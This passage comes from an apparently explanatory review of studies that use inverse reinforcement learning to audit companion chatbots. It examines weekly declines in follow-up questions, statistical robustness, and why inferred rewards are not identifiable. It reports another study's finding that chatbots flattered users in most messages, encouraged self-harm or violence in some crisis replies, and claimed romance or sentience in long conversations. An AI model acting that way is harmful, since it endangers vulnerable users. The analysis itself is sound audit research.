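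Chu and colleagues interpret the changes as gradual disengagement. This fits internal distress better than external distress, where the chatbot replaced questions mostly with advice and expressions of care (although neither increase is significant by itself). The labeling could also explain part of the change after internal distress, because a reply that suggests professional help is labeled as a referral whatever else it contains. If GPT-4.1 kept asking questions but began adding a line about seeing a therapist, the labeled log would show fewer questions and more referrals.

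### What kind of reply became more common

Boundary-setting, pushback and referral share a category but have different implications for a user, so Chu and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 sort the replies in that category by type. Of GPT-4.1's 136 such replies, 54% were referrals, 28% set a boundary and 17% pushed back on what the user said.

Boundary-setting, referral and pushback together grew from 0.97% of GPT-4.1's replies in the first week to 2.50% in the fourth. Boundary-setting made up 55% of the increase, referral 37% and pushback 8%. But the first week had only 21 such replies, and pushback's part of the increase was about 0.12 percentage points, or roughly two replies in the fourth week. When Chu and colleagues compared the early weeks, pooled, with the later weeks, pooled, pushback made up 23% of the increase.

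Pushback and boundary-setting are also the hardest categories to tell apart. In a blind check of 48 replies from all three platforms, an author agreed with Opus on 87.5%, and every disagreement was about whether a reply was pushback or boundary-setting. The data support the claim that most of the increase was not pushback, but not a precise breakdown of the increase.

The breakdown also covers replies to every kind of message, but the significant trend is only for replies to internal distress. If internal distress was as common in the GPT-4.1 conversations as in the whole corpus, those replies account for only about two fifths of the overall increase. The chatbot could have been setting boundaries mainly in conversations unrelated to distress.

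### Whether the users changed

Chu and colleagues checked whether changes in what users said might explain the drift. The mix of the five states didn't shift detectably from week to week. A permutation test, which shuffles the data to see what chance would produce, gave p = 0.578, and the association between week and state was tiny (0.047 on a scale from 0 to 1). Across all states, the share of follow-up questions fell by 6.2 points, and by 6.3 when the researchers held the mix of states at its first-week values. Conversation length showed no clear trend.

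The trends don't depend only on Gemini's labels. When Opus relabelled all the GPT-4.1 conversations, boundary, pushback and referral still rose every week. The decline in questions also appeared when Opus relabelled a fifth of the conversations with varying amounts of context.

Users may still have disclosed more within a state. Chu and colleagues could measure one such change, a rise from 3.0% to 4.3% in the share of messages labelled "not vulnerable" that came close to vulnerability. They argue that this would, if anything, hide some of the decline in questions. Their argument assumes that more vulnerable messages prompt more questions, which may not hold, since they also found that GPT-4.1 asked high-risk users fewer questions after external distress.

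### The same trend in plain frequencies

Chu and colleagues rechecked their results without IRL, using the mixed-effects model with a separate baseline for each user. The table shows its slopes beside those from IRL.

| Follow-up questions after | IRL: points per week (corrected p) | Plain frequencies: points per week (corrected p) |
|---|---|---|
| External distress | −6.5 (0.047) | −9.3 (below 0.001) |
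| Internal distress | −8.3 (0.035) | −5.6 (0.109) |
| Help-seeking | −2.3 (0.084) | −2.8 (0.016) |

The decline after external distress is the best-supported finding about change over time, and the evidence for it is stronger from the mixed-effects model than from IRL. The two methods disagree about where the decline is steepest. One likely reason is that IRL pools all the turns in a week, which gives talkative people more influence, while the mixed-effects model starts from one share per person per week.

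The rise in boundary, pushback and referral after internal distress has no such check. Chu and colleagues list only the combinations for which the mixed-effects model converged, and this one is missing.

The paper describes the two analyses as independent, but both use the same conversations and labels. Their agreement shows that IRL didn't create the decline after external distress, but not that the decline would appear with another group of users.

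### Resampling conversations instead of people

The GPT-4.1 data contain 386 conversations from 110 people. Chu and colleagues resampled individual conversations, which treats them as independent. Conversations from the same person tend to resemble each other, so this approach often makes intervals too narrow.

Resampling conversations instead of people is a smaller problem for the weekly trends than it appears. Hwang and colleagues report that 110, 95, 91 and 84 participants completed the four weeks, which makes 380 sessions. Nearly every conversation within a week therefore came from a different person, so the two kinds of resampling were almost the same.

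The same people appear in more than one week, so resampling each week separately can make the intervals too wide. If GPT-4.1 always asks some people more questions than others, following the same people from week one to week four cancels out those differences. Separate resampling doesn't, because a resample can include someone in week one and omit them in week four. If everyone completes all four weeks, each week is equally noisy, and one person's results in any two weeks have a correlation of ρ, then the true variance of the slope is 1 − ρ times the variance from separate resampling. With ρ at 0.5, the published intervals would be about 40% too wide.

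The intervals could still be too narrow if people's trends differed greatly, with some people getting far fewer questions over time and others getting more, or if one week's conversation resembled the next but not later ones. An analyst could cover these cases by resampling people and keeping each person's weeks together. The mixed-effects model doesn't fully replace this, because it gives each person a separate baseline but not a separate trend.

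Results that pool the four weeks are more affected by correlation between a person's conversations, because the average participant contributed 3.5 of them. If that correlation were 0.3, an interval for GPT-4.1's average policy would need to be about 1.3 times as wide as one that treats the conversations as independent. This affects the comparison with Character.AI and Replika and the comparisons between groups of GPT-4.1 users. Chu and colleagues mark which of those intervals exclude zero but don't print the intervals in the paper, so a reader can't tell which would still exclude zero if they were widened.

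### High-risk and strongly attached users

Chu and colleagues also examined whether a chatbot treats some users differently. They grouped each platform's users by psychological risk, which combines questionnaires on depression, anxiety and loneliness, and by the strength of their bond with their companion. They compared results by age, gender and conversation content as well.

Together these gave 735 comparisons, of which 518 had at least 20 turns in the relevant state for both groups. At the usual 5% level, about 26 of the 518 would look significant even if no group differed from any other. Chu and colleagues therefore applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction to all 518, and 12 differences larger than 5 points remained significant. Five differences passed a further family-wise test, which aims to keep the chance of even one false finding below 5%.

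| System | Groups compared | User's message | Reply | Difference (points) | Passes family-wise test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Emotional-support minus casual conversations | Not vulnerable | Other | −33 | Yes |
| GPT-4.1 | Emotional-support minus casual conversations | Not vulnerable | Relational caring | +16 | Yes |
| GPT-4.1 | Emotional-support minus casual conversations | External distress | Other | −9 | Yes |
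| Character.AI | Personal minus coding conversations | Not vulnerable | Functional support | −46 | Yes |
| Character.AI | Personal minus coding conversations | Not vulnerable | Other | +27 | Yes |
| Replika | Venting and roleplay minus introductory chats | Not vulnerable | Other | −21 | No |
| GPT-4.1 | High minus low psychological risk | External distress | Follow-up question | −27 | No |
| Replika | High minus low psychological risk | Internal distress | Belief agreement | −13 | No |
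| Replika | Strong minus weak bond | External distress | Functional support | +28 | No |
| GPT-4.1 | Ages 28–36 minus 27 and under | Internal distress | Functional support | −37 | No |
| GPT-4.1 | Ages 28–36 minus 27 and under | Help-seeking | Functional support | −28 | No |
| GPT-4.1 | Over 36 minus 28–36 | Help-seeking | Functional support | +30 | No |

The five firmest results are all about what people discussed rather than who they were, and they are unsurprising. A chatbot gives less technical advice when nobody is asking about code, and makes less small talk when the conversation is about someone's mental health. Chu and colleagues treat only these five results as confirmatory and call the rest exploratory.

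The results most relevant to safety are exploratory. GPT-4.1 asked high-risk users follow-up questions 27 points less often after external distress. This could mean it engages less with the people who most need attention. But high-risk users may explain more in each message, which leaves less to ask, or more often say things that trigger a referral.

The group sizes are also unclear. Chu and colleagues list 61 high-risk and 95 low-risk GPT-4.1 users in one place, and 53 and 57 in another. Only the second pair adds up to the 110 participants. The first adds up to 156, which doesn't match the number of conversations either.

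Replika gave strongly attached users 28 points more advice after external distress than it gave weakly attached users, but the weakly attached group had only 12 conversations. GPT-4.1 gave strongly attached users 19 points less advice when they asked for help and 10 points more caring, though neither difference was statistically significant after correction. The GPT-4.1 comparison used people's attachment to their own companion on Replika or Character.AI, measured before the study began, so it doesn't show how GPT-4.1 treats someone who has grown attached to GPT-4.1.

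Chu and colleagues nevertheless call a decline in follow-up questions the common thread in their findings. Their results support this only for GPT-4.1. They have no weekly data for Character.AI or Replika, and Replika asked high-risk users questions 26 points more often after internal distress, although that difference was not significant after correction either.

### Studies that count behaviours without IRL

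The closest comparison is *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 391,562 messages from 19 users who believed a chatbot had harmed them. All 19 showed signs of delusional thinking. For each kind of user message, the researchers counted how often a given chatbot behaviour appeared within the next three messages. Apart from the longer window, these are the same conditional frequencies that IRL mostly reproduces.

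In 69 messages, users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbot acknowledged their feelings in 66.2% of these cases, and discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56.4%. It encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. Users expressed violent thoughts in 82 messages, after which the chatbot discouraged violence in 16.7% of cases and encouraged it in 33.3%. (One passage gives 17% for encouragement, apparently a slip, since the paper's introduction also says a third.)

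Both studies suggest that chatbots rarely challenge users. Opus labelled only about 23 of GPT-4.1's replies as pushback in four weeks of conversation, and Moore and colleagues found signs of sycophancy in more than 70% of chatbot messages. Both also found that behaviour varies with the length of the interaction, though they measured length differently. Chu and colleagues measured change over weeks, while Moore and colleagues found that chatbots in delusional conversations professed romantic interest or claimed to be sentient much more often when the conversation was long. Moore and colleagues have no category for follow-up questions, so their data can't confirm the decline in them.

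The agreement is less independent than it seems, because both teams used Gemini 3 Flash to label their data. Moore and colleagues checked its rare crisis labels by hand and confirmed 69 of 81 messages flagged for suicidal thoughts, but only 82 of 133 flagged for violent ones. They also chose participants because something had gone wrong, so their percentages don't describe ordinary users. However, their regression on conversation length accounts for the similarity between messages from the same person, which Chu and colleagues' resampling doesn't fully do.

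*Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) instead held the users constant by simulating them. Researchers had nine AI personas talk through 25 scenarios with Replika and then with Character.AI. On Character.AI they used only two neutral companion characters, because some characters in the catalogue are toxic by design. Of Character.AI's replies, 46.9% had a neutral emotional tone and 15.1% a caring one. This fits the many "other" replies in the donated chats, but only loosely, because advice can also have a neutral tone.

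Most other long-running studies measure the users instead of the replies, so they can't show whether a chatbot's policy changed. Chandra and Hernandez (2025), in *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent*, encouraged 89 people to use a commercial chatbot for social and emotional conversations in a five-week study and found that the participants became more comfortable seeking personal help from AI. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) includes a 28-day trial with 981 people that varied the topic of conversation. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 439 Character.AI users twice, about a year apart, and linked sustained companionship to lower well-being.

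A smaller study, *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026), helps interpret the fall in questions. In it, 19 people used a companion with memory for 14 days. They felt understood when it explored their circumstances and acknowledged their feelings, which supports Chu and colleagues' view that questions matter. They also rated its guided conversations as more helpful over time. If a chatbot gets better at helping someone as it learns about them, asking fewer questions in week four isn't necessarily a sign of disengagement.

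As of October 2026, no other team appears to have published a replication of the IRL results, and there is little evidence about newer models. In Moore and colleagues' data, 81.0% of the chats were with GPT-4o, which is older than GPT-4.1, and 11.8% were with GPT-5. They found that GPT-5 still showed sycophancy and delusional content, but they had too little data to compare it with GPT-4o. Chu and colleagues are collecting more donated transcripts to test the differences between groups of users. Testing the four-week decline again would instead require repeated conversations between a current model and a new group of people.

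## Why the policy does not reveal the reward

The findings about GPT-4.1, Character.AI and Replika all concern the response policy. Maximum causal entropy IRL also produces a reward for every combination of state and reply, but these rewards don't show what the chatbot values, because many different rewards produce exactly the same policy. Collecting more conversations doesn't help to choose between them.

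### One free number for each state

Cao and colleagues describe every reward that could lie behind a given policy. Start with a policy π that gives every reply some probability, a transition model P and a discount factor γ. Assign any number v(s) to each state, and define

R(s,a) = log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′|s,a) v(s′), summed over the possible next states s′

An agent that plans as the method assumes would follow π if it had this reward. Setting v to 0 in every state gives R = log π, the shortcut from the two-state example.

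To prove this, suppose the long-run value V(s) of each state equals v(s). Q(s,a) is the reward plus the discounted value of the next state, so the last term of R cancels and leaves Q(s,a) = log π(a|s) + v(s). The exponentials of these Q values sum to exp(v(s)), because the probabilities in each state sum to 1. V(s) is the logarithm of that sum, which is v(s), as we supposed. The resulting policy is exp(Q − V), which equals π.

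The equations must also have no other solution, since another V could bring another policy with it. Let g(s) be the difference between some other solution and v(s). Substituting it into the equations gives

exp g(s) = Σ π(a|s) exp(γ Σ P(s′|s,a) g(s′))

At the state where g is largest, the right-hand side is an average of exponentials, none of them greater than exp(γ × the largest g), so the largest g is at most γ times itself. Since γ is below 1, the largest g can't be positive. By the same reasoning, the smallest g can't be negative, so g is 0 everywhere.

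No reward outside this family produces π. For any reward that produces π, rearranging π = exp(Q − V) gives the formula above, with that reward's V in place of v.

Counting the unknowns leads to the same conclusion. With five states and seven replies, there are 35 rewards, but the policy has only 30 independent probabilities. That leaves five numbers undetermined, one for each state. One of the five is harmless, because adding the same amount to every v raises all 35 rewards equally and affects no choice. The other four can change how the rewards compare with each other, and therefore what a reader concludes from the table.

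Cao and colleagues also tested this on a randomly generated problem with 10 states and 5 actions. They gave the fitting procedure the exact policy and transition model, so there was no sampling error. From six random starting points, the procedure found rewards that reproduced the policy almost perfectly but didn't match the true reward.

### The two-state example with another reward

The invented chatbot asks distressed users (D) a question 60% of the time and calm users (C) 20% of the time, and otherwise gives advice. Distressed users stay distressed with probability 0.7 after a question and 0.4 after advice, and γ is 0.9. Now set v(D) = 2 and v(C) = 0. The reward for asking a distressed user a question is

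log 0.6 + 2 − 0.9 × 0.7 × 2 = 0.229

and the reward for advising one is

log 0.4 + 2 − 0.9 × 0.4 × 2 = 0.364

| State and reply | Reward with v = 0 in both states | Reward with v(D) = 2, v(C) = 0 | Probability of the reply under either |
|---|---|---|---|
| D, ask | −0.51 | 0.23 | 60% |
| D, advise | −0.92 | 0.36 | 40% |
| C, ask | −1.61 | −1.97 | 20% |
| C, advise | −0.22 | −0.40 | 80% |

Advice to a distressed user now earns more immediate reward than a question, yet the chatbot still asks a question 60% of the time. It does so because a question is more likely to keep the user distressed, and under this reward function, distress leads to higher rewards in later turns.

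An analyst using the left-hand column might report that the chatbot values curiosity about a user's distress. The same analyst might use the right-hand column to report that it values advice but asks questions to prolong the distress. The second report would alarm a regulator, but the log supports both reports equally well.

Changing v can change the gap between two replies' rewards, and so reverse their ranking, only if the replies affect users differently. In state D, the reward for asking minus the reward for advising is 0.41 − 0.27 × (v(D) − v(C)), so advising has the higher reward once v(D) exceeds v(C) by more than 1.5. In state C, the two replies have more similar effects, so asking has the higher reward only if v(D) is at least 15.4 below v(C). Asking a distressed user would then have a reward of about −6 and advising one about −11. Someone willing to rule out rewards of that magnitude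 could still conclude that advising has the higher reward for calm users.

### How to read a table of inferred rewards

The policy determines Q(s,a) − V(s), the long-run value of a reply compared with the value of the state. But that quantity is log π(a|s), so it adds nothing to what the reply shares already show. The policy doesn't determine how much of a reply's value comes from the reply itself and how much from what it leads to. Chu and colleagues describe R(s,a) as the relative preference for a reply in a state, which is true of Q but not, in general, of R.

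Their software still returns a single table because, when many rewards fit equally well, its L2 penalty selects the one with the smallest sum of squares. In the two-state example, a very weak penalty would select rewards of 0.25 for asking and −0.24 for advising when the user is distressed, and −0.68 for asking and 0.68 for advising when the user is calm. These numbers depend on a convention that rewards should be small, and the conversations provide no evidence for it. A penalty that weighted common combinations more heavily than rare ones would generally select a different table with the same policy.

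Repeating the procedure can't reveal the problem. When Chu and colleagues relabelled a fifth of the conversations with more context and refitted the model, GPT-4.1's rewards correlated at 0.97 to 0.99 with the earlier ones. This shows that the labels are stable, but applying the same convention to nearly the same data gives nearly the same reward, whether or not that reward is right.

One of their checks would also be hard to interpret if they ran it as described. To choose between IRL variants, they say they checked whether the reply with the highest inferred reward in each state was also the most frequent one. With the values in the right-hand column of the table above, a model that fits perfectly would fail this test for distressed users. They probably compared probabilities instead, because they also report scores for variants with a state-only reward, which gives every reply in a state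 the same reward and so has no highest-reward reply to compare.

Their main findings don't depend on any of this, since they state them as differences in π(a|s).

### Potential shaping

The free numbers resemble the potentials in a well-known result from ordinary reinforcement learning. Designers sometimes add bonuses to a reward to speed up training and need to know which bonuses won't change what the agent finally learns. Cao and colleagues recount that Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that one kind of bonus leaves the optimal policies unchanged in every environment. The designer gives each state a number, called its potential, and the bonus for each transition is γ times the potential of the next state minus the potential of the current one.

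The v terms have the same form with the sign reversed, and they have no effect. The first turn of a conversation contributes v(s₀) − γv(s₁), the second contributes γv(s₁) − γ²v(s₂), and so on. When these are added up, everything cancels except v(s₀), which depends only on how the conversation began. The chatbot can't change that, so every course of action gets the same bonus.

Ng, Harada and Russell's bonus depends on the state that follows, so it cancels however users behave. But a table of R(s,a) has no entry for the next state, so it has to use the bonus averaged over possible next states, and that average is correct for only one transition model. Two tables can therefore imply the same policy for the logged users but different policies for users who react differently.

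### Scale and discount factor

The formula also assumes that the amount of randomness in the agent's choices is known. Cao and colleagues represent this randomness with a coefficient that multiplies log π, and Chu and colleagues use the maximum causal entropy method with this coefficient set to 1. Doubling both the coefficient and all the rewards leaves the policy unchanged. A large reward could therefore reflect either a strong preference or a low sampling temperature, so comparing the size of Replika's rewards with GPT-4.1's would mean little.

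The other setting is the discount factor, γ. The proof works for any γ from 0 up to, but not including, 1, so every policy has a matching reward at every discount factor. The reward log π matches the policy at all of them. An analyst therefore cannot use conversation logs to tell whether 0.95 is a better choice than 0.5 without restricting the reward in some way. Economists face the same problem when they infer people's preferences from a series of decisions, and *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes* (Magnac and Thesmar, 2002) is a standard reference on it.

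### Could the chatbot be bad at getting what it wants?

The theorem assumes that the analyst knows how the chatbot turns a reward into replies. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They use *planner* to mean a rule that turns a reward into a policy. They write about people, whose mistakes a helpful machine would have to separate from their wishes, but the argument also applies to a chatbot.

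Suppose a chatbot asks distressed users a question 60% of the time. It might have a reward for asking and tend to choose replies with high rewards. It might instead have a penalty for asking and tend to choose replies with low rewards. Or it could have no reward at all and draw its replies from a fixed table. All three pairs of planner and reward predict the same log.

The argument's first premise is that a planner and a reward jointly produce behaviour, and that an observer sees only the behaviour. This seems right for people, but a chatbot may have no separate reward to find. An analyst can define the effective reward relative to one fixed planner, as maximum causal entropy IRL in effect does, and then there is no true planner-reward pair to identify. This is a good reply to the argument, but the effective reward then only summarises behaviour and is no longer evidence of what the system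 is trying to achieve.

The next premise is that any reward is compatible with any policy, because we can always choose a planner that returns the observed policy whatever the reward is. Such a planner isn't a serious account of a person, and Armstrong and Mindermann don't treat it as one. They ask whether some general principle rules it out, and the obvious candidate is simplicity.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Since applying the planner to the reward yields the policy, no pair can be much simpler than the policy. But the absurd pair is close to the simplest possible, because it consists of little more than the policy and a short instruction to ignore the reward. A sensible account of a person also has to record which actions are mistakes, which they argue makes it longer. Reversing the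 sign of both the planner and the reward adds only a few symbols to the program, so simplicity barely distinguishes an agent that wants something from one that wants the opposite and is bad at getting it.

The argument's weakest point is its measure of simplicity, because a program's length depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that someone could design a language in which the sensible pair is the shortest, and that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable, so their result is partly informal. But an analyst who picked a language because it favoured the sensible pair would be assuming the answer.

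A more practical approach is to learn the planner from separate evidence, such as tasks where the reward is known. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) point out that the impossibility results apply to learning the planner and the reward together from one stream of data. They also note that Shah and colleagues (2019) ran into significant practical difficulties when learning the two in separate steps.

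Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an analyst needs *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about the reward or the planner that can't be derived from observation alone. People seem to share many of these, since they often agree about when someone is acting irrationally. But if a companion app answers a distressed message with small talk, that might be an error, a habit copied from its training data or what the company intended, and we have no common understanding of chatbots' mistakes to help us decide which.

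Language models choose each token with probability proportional to the exponential of a score, but this doesn't reveal the reward. The scores rank tokens, not kinds of reply, and training doesn't have to make them estimates of long-run value. Cao and colleagues' theorem also shows that any policy that gives every reply some probability fits the exponential rule.

### Which errors in the planner matter

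Skalse and Abate study a less drastic case, where the assumed planner is roughly right. They analyse the three planners that IRL researchers use most. The optimal planner always takes the best action. The Boltzmann-rational planner applies the exponential rule to ordinary long-run values. The maximum causal entropy planner applies the same rule to values that also include a bonus for random future choices. For each planner, they work out which departures from the assumed behaviour still leave the inferred reward sound.

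All three tolerate some kinds of error but are very sensitive to others. Even a mild error in the discount factor or the transition model can lead to a very large error in the inferred reward. Experiments by Chan and colleagues, which Skalse and Abate cite, also found that assuming the wrong planner can cause large errors, and that these errors shrink as the assumed planner becomes more accurate.

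In the two-state example, suppose an analyst somehow knew that v(D) was 2 and v(C) was 0. At γ = 0.9, advising a distressed user earns 0.13 more than asking. If the analyst assumed γ = 0.5, asking would appear to earn 0.11 more.

An error in the transition model can have the same effect. If the analyst put the chance of staying distressed at 0.6 after a question and 0.5 after advice, instead of 0.7 and 0.4, asking would appear to earn 0.23 more. Errors of this size are common when data are sparse. With five observations of each reply, the standard error of the difference between 0.7 and 0.4 is about 0.3, as large as the difference itself. Belief expressions on Character.AI had even fewer observations.

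A wrong guess about the amount of randomness does less harm because it multiplies every reward in the family by the same factor. Skalse and Abate find that the ambiguity in v is also harmless, as long as the analyst uses the inferred reward only in the environment it came from.

### Does a chatbot have a planning horizon?

Chu and colleagues' choice of γ = 0.95 implies a system that looks many replies ahead. It is easy to see what a horizon means for a cab driver, who accepts a slow street now to reach a fast road later. The usual form of RLHF gives a chatbot no such reason to look ahead, because the reward model scores each reply before the user has answered it. (A model may well plan within a reply, but here the whole reply is one step.)

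For a system trained only in this way, γ = 0 is the natural choice. The formula then becomes R(s,a) = log π(a|s) + v(s). Since v adds the same amount to every reply in a state, it no longer affects the gaps between replies. In the example, the reward for asking a distressed user is always 0.41 higher than the reward for advising one. This removes the ambiguity that mattered, but it also removes most of the reason to infer a reward, because the table now contains only the logarithms of the reply shares. Cao and colleagues remark that many IRL methods tacitly assume such a short-sighted agent.

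A model's responses may still show some foresight. Annotators may prefer a question because they can imagine where it would lead. People thought ahead when they wrote the conversations in the training data, and a model can copy the results without planning. A company could also train its companion app on whole conversations, or on whether users come back the next day, though outsiders generally don't know whether it does.

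A positive γ is best understood as a claim about how a chatbot would behave if its users changed. If questions began to upset people who used to welcome them, a chatbot that planned ahead would ask fewer, even if its reward for asking stayed the same. A short-sighted chatbot would keep asking as many as before. Logs from a single population of users can't show which of these a chatbot would do, but logs from two populations might.

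### What would make the reward identifiable

Cao and colleagues show that the reward can be inferred from two policies, even though one is not enough. Suppose two agents have the same reward but differ in their discount factors or in how their environments respond to them. The formula must then give the same R for both, which produces one equation for each state and reply. Five states and seven replies give 35 equations in ten unknowns, the five values of v for each agent. If the environments differ enough, the equations determine the reward up to a constant.

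*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives a test for whether two agents' transition models and discount factors differ enough to identify the reward. The analyst combines the transition models and discount factors in one matrix and computes its rank, the number of independent equations. The reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the rank is one less than twice the number of states, or 9 for five states. The paper also extends the test to three or more agents.

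In their computer experiment, Cao and colleagues added a second policy for the same reward, computed with a discount factor of 0.25 instead of 0.95. The fitting procedure then recovered the true reward up to a constant from every starting point, with errors about a tenth as large as before. They warn that even when the reward can be identified in principle, nearly redundant equations would magnify any error in the estimated policies and transitions.

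Conversations with a known end may offer a substitute for setting the discount factor, which nobody can do with a deployed chatbot. On the last turn, an agent has no future turns to plan for, so its choices depend only on immediate rewards and the value of the ending. Its policy changes as the end approaches, and Cao and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, these changes identify a reward that stays the same over time. The analyst has to know the value of the ending, and the agent needs information about when it will come. Chatbots seldom have this information, because users usually just stop writing.

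Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward is never fully identifiable, however many agents are observed, if the state includes something that evolves independently of the agent's actions and the rest of the state. The week of the study would be an example if an analyst added it to the state. The remaining ambiguity would then add the same amount to every reply in a given week without changing their ranking, which makes it less of a concern for an audit.

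Another option, instead of using a second environment, is to restrict the reward. Cao and colleagues give conditions under which a single policy identifies a reward that depends only on the state. But no such reward can produce the invented chatbot's behaviour, and state-only rewards also fitted the real data badly. Rolland and colleagues consider rewards built from a few chosen features, such as one for any question and another for any reply to distress. They find that fewer features make identification easier. The choice of features then limits how good the result can be.

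An analyst could also fix the reward for one reply in advance. Setting the reward for advice to 0 in both states of the example determines the rest of the reward table, and makes the reward for asking a distressed user a question 0.15 higher than the reward for advising one. Setting the reward for questions to 0 instead makes the difference 0.94. Each assumption gives a unique table, but we can't tell from the log which assumption to make.

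### Could groups of users serve as the two environments?

Chu and colleagues estimated separate policies for high-risk and low-risk users, and for strongly and weakly attached users. If these groups react differently to the same reply, one chatbot is in effect operating in two environments, as the theorem requires.

In the two-state example, suppose there is a second group whose distressed members find questions calming, so they stay distressed with probability 0.3 after a question and 0.6 after advice. Calm members react as before. If the true reward is log π, the chatbot still asks distressed users a question 60% of the time. If the true reward is the one with v(D) = 2, under which distress is valuable, the share falls to 35%, because questions now tend to end the distress. The rank condition holds, so the two groups together identify the reward up to a constant.

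Real groups would probably differ less. If a question left the second group distressed with probability 0.6 instead of 0.7, and nothing else changed, the predicted shares under the two rewards would be 60% and 55%. Estimating a share to within 5 points takes about 370 independent turns in that state, but some of Chu and colleagues' groups had fewer than 20.

The chatbot must also have the same reward for both groups. This could easily be false, since a developer may train a model to handle signs of serious risk differently. The assumption is partly testable because there are 35 equations and only nine unknowns, so the 26 extra equations have to agree with the solution. But a failed test wouldn't show which assumption was wrong. For instance, if the high-risk group's distressed messages are more severe, the policies would differ even though both groups' messages carry the same label.

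The hardest premise to defend is that the chatbot's policy for each group is the right one for how that group reacts. A cab driver in an unfamiliar city learns the traffic, but a model with fixed weights has only the conversation and any stored memory. From these, it would have to work out what kind of user it was talking to, predict how that user would react to a question, and adjust. GPT-4.1 asked high-risk users fewer questions after external distress, which might be such an adjustment. It might equally be a response to what those users wrote, with no prediction involved.

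Suppose instead that the chatbot ignores reactions and has the same policy for both groups. If the groups' reactions differ enough to satisfy the rank condition, the equations' only solution is R = log π plus a constant. This is a sensible result for a system that doesn't look ahead, but the analyst could have obtained it by counting how often each response appears in the logs.

A researcher with access to the model could supply the missing knowledge by stating in the system prompt how a user tends to react and changing nothing else. If the replies stayed the same, that would be evidence against planning. A change would be harder to interpret, because telling a chatbot that questions upset a user is very close to telling it not to ask any.

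## Tests on models whose training reward is known

To test an IRL method, researchers can pick a reward, train a language model to score well on it, and run the method on the model's outputs. They then compare the inferred reward with the one they picked. Nobody outside the company that makes Replika can do this comparison for a reward inferred from Replika's conversations, because it requires knowing the reward the developers used.

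The reward in these experiments usually comes from another program that scores text, such as a toxicity classifier, which estimates how offensive a sentence is. The training objective also penalizes the model for differing too much from its original version, because a model trained on the classifier's score alone could produce text that is inoffensive but meaningless.

Researchers can compare the two rewards in several ways, which test different things. Suppose the chosen reward favours replies that are polite and short, but the inferred reward favours only politeness. The inferred reward might still separate polite sentences from rude ones perfectly, so a classification test would miss the error. Ranking texts of different lengths by each reward would reveal it. Researchers can also train a fresh copy of the original model on the inferred reward and check whether it behaves like the first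 trained model. Similar behaviour wouldn't show that the rewards match, because different rewards can produce the same behaviour.

### Max-margin IRL on sorted examples

Joselowitz and colleagues used max-margin IRL, which looks for a reward that scores the expert's behaviour above every alternative by the widest possible margin. The standard method alternates between two steps. It finds the feature weights that give the expert the largest lead over the closest alternative, then generates a new alternative that scores well under those weights. It stops when the new alternative scores about as well as the expert.

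Their version works on pairs of texts, one representing a model's output after toxicity training and the other its output before. The method adjusts the weights so that the first text scores higher, with a heavier penalty when the order is wrong. They applied it to the 70-million- and 410-million-parameter versions of Pythia, a family of small open models.

The paper reports that the inferred rewards classified sentences as toxic or non-toxic with 84.15% accuracy for the 70M model and 88.52% for the 410M model. The accuracies calculated from its appendix are lower. On a test set of 250 toxic and 250 non-toxic sentences, the 70M reward recognised 99.2% of the non-toxic sentences but only 50% of the toxic ones, an overall accuracy of 74.6%. The 410M reward recognised 74.0% of the non-toxic sentences and 95.2% of the toxic ones, an overall accuracy of 84.6%, which is closer than 88.52% to the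 "up to 85%" in the paper's abstract.

The choice of pairs is a more serious problem, because an analyst who sorts the sentences by toxicity before fitting has already supplied the answer the method is supposed to find. In a small demonstration with sentences that attach an adjective to a person or thing, Joselowitz and colleagues used the trained model's non-toxic outputs as expert examples and the earlier model's toxic outputs as the contrast. In the main experiments, they drew 50 toxic and 50 non-toxic sentences at a time from a pool of 1,500, and they describe the aim as learning from perfect demonstrations.

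Suppose the developer had rewarded short replies and ignored toxicity. Both the trained model and the earlier model would still produce some toxic and some non-toxic text. If the analyst kept only the trained model's non-toxic outputs and the earlier model's toxic ones, the method would wrongly infer that the developer had rewarded non-toxic text.

A comparison with the true reward suggests that something like this happened. The 410M model's inferred reward and the true reward model classified 72.0% of the test sentences the same way. The inferred reward was right and the true one wrong on another 14.6%, and the reverse was true on the remaining 13.4%. The true reward model was therefore about 83.4% accurate. Two classifiers with these accuracies would agree on roughly 70% to 73% of the sentences even if their mistakes were unrelated, so the inferred reward looks more like a second toxicity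 classifier than a copy of the true reward model.

Joselowitz and colleagues count it in the method's favour that the inferred rewards predicted the toxicity labels slightly better than the true reward did. That would be a success for a classifier, but a method meant to recover a particular reward should also reproduce that reward's mistakes, which would especially interest an auditor.

One result suggests otherwise. When the inference was repeated with models whose toxicity training had gone badly and barely changed their outputs, the 70M reward classified every test sentence as non-toxic. If sorted labels had supplied all the information here too, the quality of the training wouldn't have mattered, so these pairs presumably reflected what the models wrote. The result shows that the method fails, as it should, when the two models behave alike, but not that it recovers the reward when they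 differ.

The numbers below are the probabilities of toxic output on a standard set of prompts after retraining. The inferred rewards come from the well-trained models.

| Model | Before toxicity training | Trained on the true reward | Trained on the inferred reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 12.38% | 6.71% | 6.15% |
| Pythia 410M | 23.65% | 22.16% | 22.29% |

The smaller model's toxicity fell by about half with both the true reward and the inferred one. Training with any competent toxicity classifier might have done the same, so this is weak evidence that the method recovered the true reward. The larger model gives hardly any evidence, because the true reward lowered its toxicity by only 1.5 percentage points, leaving little change for the inferred reward to reproduce.

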